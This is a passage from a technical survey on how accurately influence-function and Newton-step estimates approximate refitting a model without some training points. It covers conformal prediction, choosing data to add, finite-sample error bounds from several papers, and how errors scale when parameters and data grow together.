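In simulations with logistic regression, Abad and colleagues compared the approximate scores with exact ones, averaging over 100 test points. The error grew as the number of features increased from 5 to 100, and fell with more training data or a stronger penalty. With 600 training points, the average difference between approximate and exact p-values was below 0.001. One training point's score moving from above the candidate's to below it, or the reverse, changes the p-value by 1/601, so the average difference was equivalent to less than one such move. Beyond 500 training points, the approximate and exact methods had the same error rate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

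Exact full conformal prediction was too slow for the real datasets, so those experiments compare the approximation with faster conformal methods. One of these, split conformal prediction, avoids refitting by holding back part of the data, here 20%, to calibrate the prediction sets. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with a three-layer network, the deleted version's sets were about 8% smaller than those of split conformal prediction, averaged over error rates from 0 to 0.2, and 17% smaller than those of CV+, a method based on cross-validation. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the deleted version's actual error rates on CIFAR-10 were between 0.18 and 0.21 for all five models.

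Those error rates come from only 100 test points, and no theorem guarantees them. The conformal guarantee requires a procedure that treats all $n+1$ points alike, but the influence estimate treats the candidate differently from the points used in the original fit.

### Conformal prediction for continuous outcomes

When the outcome is a number, there are infinitely many candidate labels, but for ridge regression the exact formula covers them all. The candidate's residual after the refit is $(y - x^\top\hat\theta)/(1+h)$, and every training residual is also linear in $y$, so we can compute the values of $y$ at which the ranking changes.

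Without the correction factor $1+h$, the influence estimate would make the candidate's residual $(1-h)(y - x^\top\hat\theta)$. At $h = 1$ this is zero for every $y$, so every possible outcome would appear to fit perfectly and the prediction interval would be infinitely wide.

Tailor and colleagues apply the corrected formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear near its trained parameters. On a yacht dataset with 308 examples, their 90% intervals were 38% narrower than those of split conformal prediction. Coverage was 87.4%, within the range they accepted as consistent with 90%. On a protein dataset with 45,730 examples, coverage was 87.5%, too low by the same standard. The approximation error from adding one point should be smaller in the larger dataset, so something else probably caused the low coverage. The network for the protein data had three hidden layers instead of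 one, and Tailor and colleagues note that trained networks are often not at a minimum.

*Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) restores the guarantee by including the test input in the training set from the start, with a placeholder outcome such as zero. An influence function then estimates how the fit changes when that outcome is replaced by each candidate value. This takes one fit per test input, but the Hessian already includes the new point's curvature. With a squared loss, the estimate is exact however far the input is from the rest of the data.

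For other smooth convex losses, they prove a bound on the error for any finite $n$. Their method is a form of kernel regression, and they assume that the loss has a bounded third derivative. If the kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs, is also bounded, the error is at most of order

$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma^3n^2},\;\frac{1}{\gamma n}\Big) = \min\Big(\frac{n}{\lambda^3},\;\frac1\lambda\Big) .$$

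The second term has the same order as the bound for making no correction. The influence estimate therefore improves the guaranteed rate only if $\lambda$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$. With $\gamma$ constant, the estimate's bound falls as $1/n^2$. If $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, the estimate's bound falls only as $1/n$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for no correction.

To avoid wrongly excluding a candidate, Razafindrakoto and colleagues then lower its score by the maximum possible error and raise each training score by its own maximum error. The resulting set always contains the full conformal set, so it keeps the coverage guarantee, and its excess width shrinks at the same rate as the error bound. In 100 simulations with datasets of 200 points, these intervals covered about 90% of outcomes, as intended, and were shorter on average than those of split conformal prediction and two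 methods without influence functions.

### Choosing which points to add

Influence estimates for additions can also guide which new data to collect. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) ranks candidate points by how much adding them is estimated to lower a target loss, and *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) estimates how adding a set of points would change a test prediction.

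The overestimate distorts such rankings in favour of remote points. Suppose the estimated improvements in a prediction are 1.1 for a candidate with $h = 0.1$ and 2.5 for one with $h = 4$. In ridge regression the actual improvements are 1.0 and 0.5, so the estimates rank the two candidates in the wrong order. Adding up the estimates for similar points also overstates their combined effect, because each estimate ignores the curvature that the other points would add. Adding ten copies of a point with $h = 0.1$ has five times the effect estimated for one copy, but the estimates add up to ten times.

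In active learning, the analyst chooses which inputs to have labelled, so their labels are not yet known. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) points out that influence estimates then require a made-up label, which is impractical in regression, and instead uses the influence of points already in the training set. Eaton shows that averaging the influence over the labels the model expects gives zero in least squares, because the model expects its errors to be zero on average. Eaton therefore averages the square of the influence, which measures how much a point could change the model but not whether the change would improve it. Since $h$ does not depend on the label, an analyst using ridge regression could divide that average by $(1+h)^2$ to remove the bias towards remote inputs.

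*ZOIF* (2026) uses the formula to select training data for language models, but its scores don't approximate the effect of a refit. It computes them at a pretrained model that has not reached a minimum of the reference objective, so the gradient of that objective would move the parameters even if no point were added. The scores are therefore only a local guide to which examples are likely to help.

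## What bounds are proved for a finite training set?

If the objective is smooth and strongly convex, the influence estimate lies within a constant times $1/n^2$ of the leave-one-out refit. The proofs apply to a fixed, finite dataset and give formulas for the constants. Because the constants describe worst cases, the bounds can be many times larger than the actual errors.

### The argument in two steps

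Let $F_{-i} = F - \ell_i$ again be the objective without point $i$, and $H_{-i}$ its Hessian at the old parameters $\hat\theta$. The argument uses three numbers:

- $\mu$, the smallest curvature of $F_{-i}$ in any direction and at any parameters;
- $M$, the most that the Hessian of $F_{-i}$ can change per unit of distance;
- $B_i$, the largest curvature of the removed point's own loss at $\hat\theta$.

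The first step is to bound the gradient of $F_{-i}$ at the influence estimate $\hat\theta + u$, where $u = H^{-1}g_i$. At the actual refit this gradient is zero. A Taylor expansion around $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\nabla F_{-i}(\hat\theta+u) = -g_i + H_{-i}u + R, \qquad \|R\| \le \tfrac{M}{2}\|u\|^2 .$$

The remainder $R$ arises because the Hessian changes between $\hat\theta$ and the estimate. A fraction $t$ of the way there, it has changed by at most $Mt\|u\|$. Averaging this over $t$ and multiplying by $\|u\|$ gives $\|R\| \le \frac M2\|u\|^2$. Since $H_{-i} = H - \nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ and $Hu = g_i$, the first two terms sum to $-\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)\,u$. The gradient at the estimate therefore has norm at most $B_i\|u\| + \frac M2\|u\|^2$.

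The second step turns this gradient into a distance. By strong convexity, a point where the slope of $F_{-i}$ has length $s$ is at most $s/\mu$ from the minimum. The full Hessian $H$ has at least as much curvature as $H_{-i}$, so $\|u\| \le \|g_i\|/\mu$, and

$$\|\hat\theta + u - \hat\theta_{-i}\| \;\le\; \frac{B_i\|g_i\|}{\mu^2} + \frac{M\|g_i\|^2}{2\mu^3} .$$

The first term bounds the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step, and the second bounds the gap between the Newton step and the refit. For the Newton-step estimate, $H_{-i}u = g_i$, so only the second term remains.

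Both $\mu$ and $M$ are sums over the training points. If they grow in proportion to $n$ while $B_i$ and $\|g_i\|$ stay bounded, both terms are of order $1/n^2$. The second term has this order because it has one factor of $n$ in the numerator and three in the denominator.

### From absolute to relative error

An absolute error of order $1/n^2$ means a relative error of order $1/n$ only if the effect of the point is not much smaller than $1/n$. The same reasoning about slopes gives a lower limit on the effect. If the curvature of $F_{-i}$ is at most $L$, its slope can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It has to change by $g_i$ on the way to the refit, so the parameters move by at least $\|g_i\|/L$. Dividing the error bound by this distance gives

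$$\text{relative error} \;\le\; L\left(\frac{B_i}{\mu^2} + \frac{M\|g_i\|}{2\mu^3}\right),$$

which is of order $1/n$ when $L$, $\mu$ and $M$ are all proportional to $n$. A point with a tiny gradient has a tiny effect, but the bound on its relative error is no worse.

This holds for the parameter vector as a whole. A particular test prediction may barely change because the effects of the parameter changes cancel. Its relative error can then be large, even though its absolute error is still of order $1/n^2$.

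The argument also assumes that $\hat\theta$ is an exact minimum. If the optimiser stops early and leaves a gradient $r$, the bound grows by $\|r\|/\mu$, so a leftover gradient as large as that of one data point can cause an error as large as the effect of removing the point. When Giordano and colleagues fitted a model of gene activity, several common optimisers often stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the approximation did not work very well there. Switching to a more exact second-order optimiser considerably improved the match with refits.

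### A bound for the Newton step

Koh and colleagues apply the two steps to the removal of a group of $k$ points. Their Proposition 1 concerns any quantity $q$, such as a test prediction, whose slope is at most $C_f$:

$$\big|q(\hat\theta_{\text{refit}}) - q(\hat\theta_{\text{Newton}})\big| \;\le\; \frac{n\,k^2\,C_f\,C_H\,C_\ell^2}{(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3} .$$

Here $C_H$ is the most that one point's Hessian can change per unit of distance, so $nC_H$ replaces $M$. The constant $C_\ell$ is the largest gradient of any training point at the fit, so $kC_\ell$ bounds the gradient of the whole group. The constant $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. The result is twice the bound derived above because the proof uses a weaker version of the second step.

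For a fixed $k$, the bound falls as $1/n^2$ if the curvature grows with $n$. The bound does not shrink if $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$.

However, the proposition has a gap. It uses the curvature $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$ at the old parameters with all the points included, but the second step needs a lower bound on the curvature of the remaining points everywhere between the old and refitted parameters. A convex loss guarantees only that this curvature is at least $\lambda$.

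The logistic model with only an intercept is a counterexample to the proposition. With 100 points, one of them positive, and a penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-10}$, the fitted intercept is $-4.6$. The Newton step for removing the positive point gives $-5.6$, but refitting gives $-24.4$. The error is therefore 18.8, which exceeds the proposition's bound of 9.7. Replacing $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$ with $\lambda$ makes the proposition correct, but the bound is then extremely large in this example.

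### Bounds for single points and for cross-validation

Wilson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a minimum curvature for the leave-one-out objectives themselves. They average the losses, so their curvature constant is $c = \mu/n$. For every point,

$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{Newton}} - \hat\theta_{-i}\| \;\le\; \frac{\kappa_2\,\|g_i\|^2}{c^2n^2} .$$

The constant $\kappa_2$ is the most that the averaged Hessian can change per unit of distance, divided by twice the curvature at the fit. So $\kappa_2$ contains a third power of the curvature, and the bound has the same form as the term $M\|g_i\|^2/(2\mu^3)$ above. A bound that covers a whole range of penalties uses the largest value of $\kappa_2$ over that range.

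They bound the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step by $B_i\|g_i\|/(c^2n^2)$, which is the other term of the two-step bound.

Their Theorem 2 turns the result for single points into one for cross-validation. Let $L_i$ be the largest curvature that the loss of point $i$ has anywhere, and let a bar denote an average over the training set. If the Newton step replaces every leave-one-out refit, the estimated cross-validation error differs from the exact one by at most

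$$\frac{\kappa_2}{c^2n^2}\,\overline{\|g_i\|^3} \;+\; \frac{\kappa_2}{c^3n^3}\,\overline{L_i\|g_i\|^3} \;+\; \frac{\kappa_2^2}{2c^4n^4}\,\overline{L_i\|g_i\|^4} .$$

An error in the parameters changes the loss on the left-out point by roughly the slope of that loss times the error. The slope at the old parameters is $g_i$, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for the change in slope from the old parameters to the refit, and the third accounts for the curvature of the loss between the refit and the estimate.

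Theorem 4 bounds the additional difference if influence estimates replace the Newton steps:

$$\frac{\overline{L_i\|g_i\|^2}}{c^2n^2} + \frac{\overline{L_i^2\|g_i\|^2}}{c^3n^3} + \frac{\overline{L_i^3\|g_i\|^2}}{2c^4n^4} .$$

Together, the two theorems show that the error of influence-based cross-validation is of order $1/n^2$. Cross-validation typically corrects the training loss by an amount of order $1/n$, so the relative error of the correction is also of order $1/n$.

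These bounds contain averages, so a few extreme points increase them less than they would increase a bound based on the largest gradient. In a dataset of 10,000 points, one gradient ten times as long as the others raises the average cubed gradient norm by about 10%, but it makes the Newton-step bound for that point 100 times as large.

### A bound for any reweighting

Giordano and colleagues prove a more general result. Their Theorem 1 covers any change in the weights of the data points, including the random reweightings of the bootstrap. They also average the losses, and they restrict the parameters to a closed and bounded region $\Omega$. The constants are:

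- $C_{op}$, the largest size of the inverse averaged Hessian anywhere in $\Omega$, which for a convex objective is 1 divided by its smallest curvature there;
- $L_h$, the most that the individual Hessians change per unit of distance near the fit, as a root mean square over the points;
- $C_w$, the root mean square of the new weights, which is just below 1 when one point is left out;
- $\delta$, the largest change that the reweighting makes to the averaged gradient or the averaged Hessian anywhere in $\Omega$, adding up the absolute values of the entries.

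If $\delta$ is small enough, then

$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{influence}} - \hat\theta_{\text{refit}}\| \;\le\; 2\,C_{op}^2\,C_{IJ}\,\delta^2, \qquad C_{IJ} = 1 + d\,C_w L_h C_{op} .$$

The proof compares Hessians instead of bounding a gradient at the estimate. The influence estimate moves the parameters by at most $C_{op}\delta$. The average Hessian between the original fit and the refit differs from the original Hessian by at most $C_{IJ}\delta$, and the inverse of that average Hessian is at most $2C_{op}$. The bound is the product of these three factors. In $C_{IJ}$, the 1 accounts for the curvature that the reweighting adds or removes directly, and the other term accounts for the change in curvature as the parameters move. "Small enough" means that the Hessian keeps at least half of its guaranteed curvature and the refit stays in the neighbourhood where $L_h$ applies.

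Corollary 1 applies the theorem to leave-one-out refits, where $\delta$ is the largest gradient or Hessian of any single point, divided by $n$. If the gradients and Hessians stay bounded as the dataset grows, $\delta$ is of order $1/n$ and the error is of order $1/n^2$.

If the gradients are bounded only in mean square, one point could account for nearly all of the sum of squares and have a gradient of order $\sqrt n$. Then $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the corollary guarantees only an error of order $1/n$. For normally distributed gradients, the error is of order $(\ln n)/n^2$.

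The weaker rate bounds the error for the worst point in the dataset. Removing an ordinary point has an effect of order $1/n$, so for such a point this bound would be no better than the one from predicting no change. But the theorem also applies to one point at a time. In that case $\delta$ depends only on that point's gradient and Hessian, and the bound for an ordinary point is again of order $1/n^2$.

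Giordano and colleagues also show that, when the training points are drawn independently from one distribution, their assumptions on the model hold with probability approaching 1 as the training set grows. This requires the average Hessian to be invertible throughout $\Omega$, and the largest magnitude over $\Omega$ of each of the loss's first three derivatives to have a finite mean square.

The three papers make different assumptions:

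| | Curvature | Gradients | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giordano and colleagues | Full-data objective, throughout $\Omega$ | Bounded throughout $\Omega$, for the $1/n^2$ rate | Closed and bounded region |
| Wilson and colleagues | Every leave-one-out objective | Finite average powers at the fit | Unrestricted if strongly convex |
| Koh and colleagues | $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$, though only $\lambda$ is safe | Largest one at the fit | Unrestricted |

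Giordano and colleagues restrict the region of allowed parameters because they must bound the gradients everywhere in it. With a squared loss, the gradient of a point grows without limit as the parameters move away from the fit.

### How loose are the bounds?

We can compute every constant for the intercept-only logistic model. Suppose 20% of the points are positive, there is no penalty, and we remove one positive point. The logistic loss is not strongly convex over all intercepts, so we restrict the predicted probability to between 10% and 30%. Each point's curvature is then at least 0.09 and changes by at most 0.0962 per unit change in the intercept. With 100 points, $C_{op} = 11.1$, $C_{IJ} = 2.07$ and $\delta = 0.009$.

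The table gives the actual error of the influence estimate and two bounds on it, as percentages of the actual change in the parameter.

| $n$ | Actual error | Two-step bound | Theorem 1 of Giordano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 11.5% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.025% | 0.12% | 0.83% |

Both bounds fall at the correct rate, but one is about 5 times too large and the other about 32 times. With 100 training points, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is more accurate than predicting no change, but little more.

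The bound is loose mostly because it uses the worst curvature and the largest gradient in the whole region. In their paper on higher-order expansions, Giordano and colleagues point out that the error of the influence estimate depends on the second derivative of the fitted parameters with respect to the data weights, evaluated at weights between the old and new ones. In this model the second derivative has a simple formula, and half its largest value is $1/(2\cdot19^2) = 0.00139$ for 100 points, close to the actual error of 0.00129. But most models have no such formula, and finding the largest value would require refitting at the intermediate weights.

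Without the restriction on the predicted probability, only a penalty can guarantee curvature. With 100 points and $\lambda = 1$, removing a positive point moves the parameter by 0.045. The two-step bound with $\mu = 1$ is 3.1, about 70 times that change.

In ridge regression the bound can be nearly exact. The Hessian is constant, so $M = 0$ and the bound reduces to $B_i\|g_i\|/\mu^2$. In the earlier balanced design with 100 points, 10 features and no penalty, the bound is 0.0039 for a typical point with a residual of 1, and the actual error is 0.0035.

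An eleventh feature can raise the bound without changing the actual error. If the new feature is uncorrelated with the others, has a mean square of 0.01 instead of 1, and equals zero for the removed point, the smallest curvature drops from 90 to 1 and the bound rises to 32. Measuring the feature in units a tenth as large would reverse this increase without changing the model's predictions.

### Bounding the change in curvature by a factor

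A different assumption, pseudo self-concordance, does not need a minimum curvature everywhere. It limits the third derivative of the loss relative to the second. Fisher and colleagues state it as

$$\big|\nabla^3\ell(\theta)[u,u,v]\big| \;\le\; R\,\|v\|\;u^\top\nabla^2\ell(\theta)\,u$$

for all directions $u$ and $v$. It follows that moving the parameters a distance $r$ multiplies or divides the curvature in any direction by at most $e^{Rr}$. For logistic regression, $R$ can be the length of the longest feature vector. For squared loss, $R$ can be zero.

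In the intercept-only model $R = 1$. Let $N$ be the length of the Newton step and $r$ the distance to the actual refit. Integrating the largest and smallest possible curvature along the way gives

$$\ln(1+N) \;\le\; r \;\le\; -\ln(1-N) .$$

With 100 points, 20 of them positive, $N = 0.0505$, so the distance from the old fit to the refit must be between 0.0493 and 0.0518. The actual distance is 0.0513. This calculation uses only quantities at the old fit and needs no restricted region or penalty.

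If only one of the 100 points is positive, the refit does not exist. In that case $N = 1.01$ and the upper limit is undefined, so an undefined limit is also a warning that the refit may not exist.

### The error from having only a sample

All the bounds so far concern refitting on the same dataset. The separate error mentioned earlier is the difference between a point's influence in the sample and its influence in the population. It matters to someone who wants to know how much a certain type of record affects such models in general. An exact refit would not remove this error, because a different sample would have given a different answer.

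Fisher and colleagues bound this sampling error for pseudo self-concordant losses. Let $\text{IF}_n(z)$ be the influence of a point $z$ computed from the sample, and $\text{IF}(z)$ the influence in the population. If $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\|\text{IF}_n(z) - \text{IF}(z)\|_{H_\star}^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{R^2\,p_\star^2}{\mu_\star\,n}\,\log^3\!\frac{d}{\eta} .$$

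The matrix $H_\star$ is the average Hessian over the population, evaluated at the parameters that minimise the population loss, and $\mu_\star$ is its smallest eigenvalue. The norm on the left, $\|v\|_{H_\star}^2 = v^\top H_\star v$, weights each direction by its curvature, so the error does not depend on the units of the features. The constant $C$ depends on how often extreme gradients and Hessians occur.

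Fisher and colleagues call $p_\star = \operatorname{tr}(H_\star^{-1}G_\star)$ the effective dimension, where $G_\star$ is the covariance of the loss gradient at a random data point. It differs from the effective degrees of freedom in ridge regression. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, $p_\star$ equals the number of parameters $d$. Otherwise it can be smaller or larger.

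The squared error falls as $1/n$, so the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The influence does not shrink with $n$, because it is a rate of change. Sampling therefore causes a relative error of order $1/\sqrt n$. In a big dataset, this is much larger than the relative error from the linear approximation, which is of order $1/n$.

For the mean, the sample and population influences of $z$ differ by exactly the distance between the sample mean and the population mean. Suppose the population has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $z = 3$.

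| $n$ | Relative error in predicting the refit with $z$ added | Typical relative sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% |

An analyst who wants to know what removing a record would do to this particular model can ignore the last column.

Fisher and colleagues tested the $1/n$ rate with linear and logistic regressions. On simulated data with nine features, the squared error fell at the predicted rate. On two real datasets, of about 20,000 and 50,000 people, they treated the full dataset as the population and computed influences from smaller samples. The error fell at roughly the predicted rate for one of the three models they fitted but not for the other two, possibly because the full datasets only approximate a population.

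They also bound the approximation error for adding a point $z$ with a share $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. The bound on the error in the rate of change, $(\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta)/\varepsilon - \text{IF}_n(z)$, is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p_\star/n} + \varepsilon$ when both terms are small. For one added point, $\varepsilon = 1/(n+1)$, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives a bound on the parameter error of order $n^{-3/2}$, instead of the $n^{-2}$ that the $\varepsilon$ term alone would give. The $\sqrt{p_\star/n}$ term is the typical distance between the fitted parameters and the population's. It is absent from the actual error, because for a fixed dataset the rate of change approaches $\text{IF}_n(z)$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

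## How does the error grow with the number of parameters?

When one point is removed from a training set of $n$ points, the relative error for a model with $d$ parameters grows roughly as $d/n$ for the influence estimate and $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step. If $d$ and $n$ increase in proportion, the Newton step therefore becomes more accurate, but the influence estimate does not, because $d/n$ stays the same.

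The bounds in the previous section depend on the number of parameters, $d$, only through their constants. For least squares with normally distributed features, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that the theorem of Giordano and colleagues covers the removal of one point only if $d^2$ is at most of order $n$, and that it then bounds the error by order $d^4/n^2$. The actual error is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$. With 100 parameters, the first rate is 100,000 times the second.

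### A bound that needs curvature only near the Newton step

Most earlier proofs assume a minimum curvature throughout a region that contains the refit, and in logistic regression only the penalty can guarantee that minimum for all parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the penalty that gives the best predictions is typically small, with $\lambda$ of order $d$. At that penalty, the older bounds on the error for one removed point are of order $n/d^2$, which rises as the dataset grows.

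Their 2026 paper replaces this assumption with one about a small ball around the Newton-step estimate, which an analyst can locate without refitting. Write $\hat\theta_N$ for that estimate and $\Delta = \hat\theta_N - \hat\theta$ for the step. The theorem uses two numbers:

- $c$, the smallest curvature of $F_{-i}$ within a distance $r$ of $\hat\theta_N$;
- $C_h$, the greatest length of $\big(\nabla^2F_{-i}(\theta) - H_{-i}\big)\Delta$ for any $\theta$ on the line from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_N$.

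If $C_h/c < r$, then $F_{-i}$ has a local minimum within $C_h/c$ of the Newton-step estimate. If the objective is convex, this minimum is the leave-one-out refit.

The proof starts from the gradient of $F_{-i}$ at the estimate, as in the earlier two-step argument. This gradient equals the change in the Hessian, multiplied by $\Delta$ and averaged along the line, so its length is at most $C_h$.

In any direction outwards from $\hat\theta_N$, the slope of $F_{-i}$ starts at $-C_h$ or higher and rises by at least $c$ per unit of distance. Beyond a distance of $C_h/c$ the slope is positive, so $F_{-i}$ increases from there to the edge of the ball. The lowest point in the ball therefore lies within $C_h/c$ of the centre. Since this point is not on the edge, it is a local minimum of $F_{-i}$.

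We can check the theorem by removing one positive point from the intercept-only model fitted to 100 points, 20 of them positive. The Newton step has length 0.0505 and reduces the curvature of the remaining points from 15.84 to 15.36, so $C_h = 0.0242$. Within $r = 0.002$ of the end of the step, the curvature is at least 15.34. The bound is then 0.0016, which is less than $r$, as the theorem requires. The actual error is 0.0008, half the bound, because the bound uses the greatest change in the Hessian along the step instead of the average. The calculation needs no penalty and no limit on the intercept. If only one of the 100 points is positive and we remove it, no radius satisfies the theorem's condition, since the refit does not exist.

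The theorem also measures the change in the Hessian only through its effect on the single vector $\Delta$. Earlier bounds used the largest change in any direction, or the sum over all entries of the matrix, and both can grow quickly with $d$.

### One removed point in logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the theorem to a simple case to find out how the error scales. The features are $d$ independent standard normal variables, there is no penalty, and the parameter vector that minimises the population loss has a length that neither grows nor shrinks with $n$. The labels need not follow a logistic model, but the number of parameters must be well below $\sqrt n$.

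A vector of $d$ standard normal features has length about $\sqrt d$, so the gradient of the loss on one training point is of order $\sqrt d$. The Hessian is of order $n$ in every direction, so removing the point moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$.

This movement is in a direction unrelated to the features of any other training point $j$. The point's score $x_j^\top\theta$ changes by about the length of the movement, $\sqrt d/n$, and its curvature changes by a similar fraction. The Newton step ignores this change in curvature, so the step's relative error is of order $\sqrt d/n$.

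Removing a training point moves the parameters largely along that point's own features, $x_i$. In that direction, the point contributes curvature of order $\|x_i\|^2 \approx d$ out of a total of order $n$. The influence estimate does not subtract this curvature, which adds a relative error of order $d/n$.

Multiplying the relative errors by the size of the effect gives the absolute rates quoted earlier, $d/n^2$ for the gap between the refit and the Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the gap between the Newton step and the influence-function estimate. The Newton step's absolute error is of the same order as the effect squared.

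The next table evaluates the relative rates for 10,000 training points. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparisons are meaningful.

| $d$ | Newton step, $\sqrt d/n$ | Influence estimate, $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

Only the first row satisfies the condition that $d$ is well below $\sqrt n = 100$. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the average rates hold as long as $d$ is at most some constant fraction of $n$. That fraction can't be too large, because with enough features a flat boundary separates the two classes and the unpenalised fit does not exist.

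Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove lower bounds of the same order, so these are the rates of the errors themselves. For the Newton step, they use the fact that lengthening the parameter vector makes the predictions more confident, which lowers the curvature. This creates a systematic third derivative along $\hat\theta$, which leaves a gradient of at least order $n\|\Delta\|^2$ at the end of the step. The curvature is at most of order $n$, so the refit must be at least order $\|\Delta\|^2$ away from that point. For the influence estimate, they show that a fixed share of the training points have predictions far enough from 0 and 1 to contribute substantial curvature.

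Up to logarithmic factors, the rates hold for the worst point as well as the average one. This depends on the features being normally distributed, which makes all the feature vectors nearly the same length. In data with skewed features or rare categories, a few points can have far higher leverage than $d/n$.

### Several removed points

If $k$ points are removed at random, their gradients partly cancel, and their sum has length of order $\sqrt{kd}$. Someone who chooses the points can pick ones whose gradients share a direction, and the length then grows in proportion to $k$ once $k$ exceeds $d$. The table gives the rates for both cases, again up to logarithms and with $k$ and $d$ well below $\sqrt n$. The entries for the two rescaled methods are upper bounds.

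| | Random set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ | $(k+\sqrt{kd})/n$ |
| Refit to Newton step | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Newton step to influence estimate | $(k+d)\sqrt{kd}/n^2$ | $(k^2+\sqrt k\,d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Newton step to rescaled estimate | $(kd+k^{3/2}\sqrt d)/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Newton step to doubly rescaled estimate | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |

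For random sets, the error relative to the effect is of order $\sqrt{kd}/n$ for the Newton step and $(k+d)/n$ for the influence estimate. The two are similar when $k$ is close to $d$, and otherwise the Newton step is more accurate. For the worst set, the Newton step has the better rate only while $k$ is well below $d$. Once $k$ exceeds $d$, both errors are of order $k^2/n^2$.

The last two rows concern the additive corrections described earlier. Dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_i$ removes the error from each point's own curvature, which is the main error when $d$ is much larger than $k$. For a random set, the remaining error is about a fraction $k/n$ of the effect, which has size $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Their product is the term $k^{3/2}\sqrt d/n^2$ in the table. The second rescaling, by $n/(n-k)$, removes this term and reduces the distance from the Newton step to the order of the Newton step's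 own error.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested all four estimates on simulated data with 65,536 points and 512 normally distributed features, removing random sets of points of various sizes. The Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much closer to the refits than the influence estimate and the singly rescaled one, especially for large sets. A second test, on film reviews, gave the same ordering. In the simulation, $d$ was twice $\sqrt n$ (256) rather than far below it, so the result supports the conjecture that the rates hold beyond the range the proof covers.

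They expect the Newton step's error to include an extra term of order $k^2d^{3/2}/n^3$ when $d$ is large and the removed set is chosen deliberately. The term comes from the third derivative of a single remaining point's loss, which is of order $\|x_j\|^3 \approx d^{3/2}$ in the direction of that point's feature vector. An adversary could remove points whose combined effect moves the parameters in that direction, which a random set is unlikely to do.

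### When parameters and data grow together

Many models have about as many parameters as training points. The Dogfish classifier has 2,048 features for 1,800 photographs, and the spam dataset has 3,294 features for 4,137 emails. Statisticians study such models by letting the number of points $n$ and the number of parameters $d$ grow together with the ratio $d/n$ fixed.

Ridge regression with standard normal features shows what happens to the leverages. The quantity $x_i^\top H_{-i}^{-1}x_i$ adds up contributions from $d$ directions. Because $x_i$ is independent of the other points, the sum is close to the trace of $H_{-i}^{-1}$ when $d$ is large. Call this value $V$. It is nearly the same for every point, and the Sherman–Morrison identity turns it into the leverage

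$$h = \frac{V}{1+V} .$$

The leverages must also add up to the effective degrees of freedom, $d - \lambda\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1})$. Removing one point hardly changes the trace, so dividing by $n$ gives

$$h = \frac dn - \gamma V .$$

This is the squared-loss case of a more general equation in Cui. Solving the two equations together gives the leverage, which is also the relative error of the influence estimate. The table uses $\gamma = 0.05$.

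| $d/n$ | Relative error of the influence estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 95% |

Neither equation contains the number of points, so with twice as many parameters as points, the influence estimate underestimates the effect by 95% whether the dataset has ten thousand or ten million points.

Since every point has nearly the same leverage here, the estimates are all too small by the same factor and still rank the points correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this explains why influence estimates often correlate closely with actual effects while understating them, a question Koh and colleagues had left open. The correlation can break down when the factors $1/(1-h_i)$ vary from point to point.

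In logistic regression they do vary. The leverage becomes

$$h_i = \frac{\phi_i''V}{1+\phi_i''V}, \qquad \phi_i'' = p_i(1-p_i),$$

again with $V$ nearly the same for every point. Suppose $V = 4$. A point with a predicted probability of 1/2 has a leverage of 0.5, while a positive point to which the model gives a probability of only 5% has a leverage of 0.16. The influence estimate misses half of the first effect and a sixth of the second. The second effect is really 1.9 times as large as the first, but the estimates make it 3.2 times as large.

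### Why the Newton step still works

Removing one point from a model with $d$ proportional to $n$ moves the parameters by order $1/\sqrt n$, much further than the usual $1/n$. The Newton step nevertheless has a vanishing relative error. Cui states a result that goes back to work by Noureddine El Karoui in 2013 and 2018. In the notation used here,

$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \hat\theta + \big[\nabla^2F_{-i}(\hat\theta_{-i})\big]^{-1}g_i + \text{remainder},$$

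where the remainder is of order $1/n$ up to logarithms. This is a Newton step except that it evaluates the Hessian at the refit instead of at the old parameters. The two Hessians are close, because the score of each remaining point changes by only about $1/\sqrt n$. The relative error is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same as the rate $\sqrt d/n$ from the first regime when $d$ is proportional to $n$.

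The removed point's own score, by contrast, changes by an amount that does not shrink as the dataset grows, because the parameters move a distance of $1/\sqrt n$ largely along that point's feature vector, which has length about $\sqrt n$. Leave-one-out cross-validation depends on these scores, so it differs substantially from the training error at any $n$.

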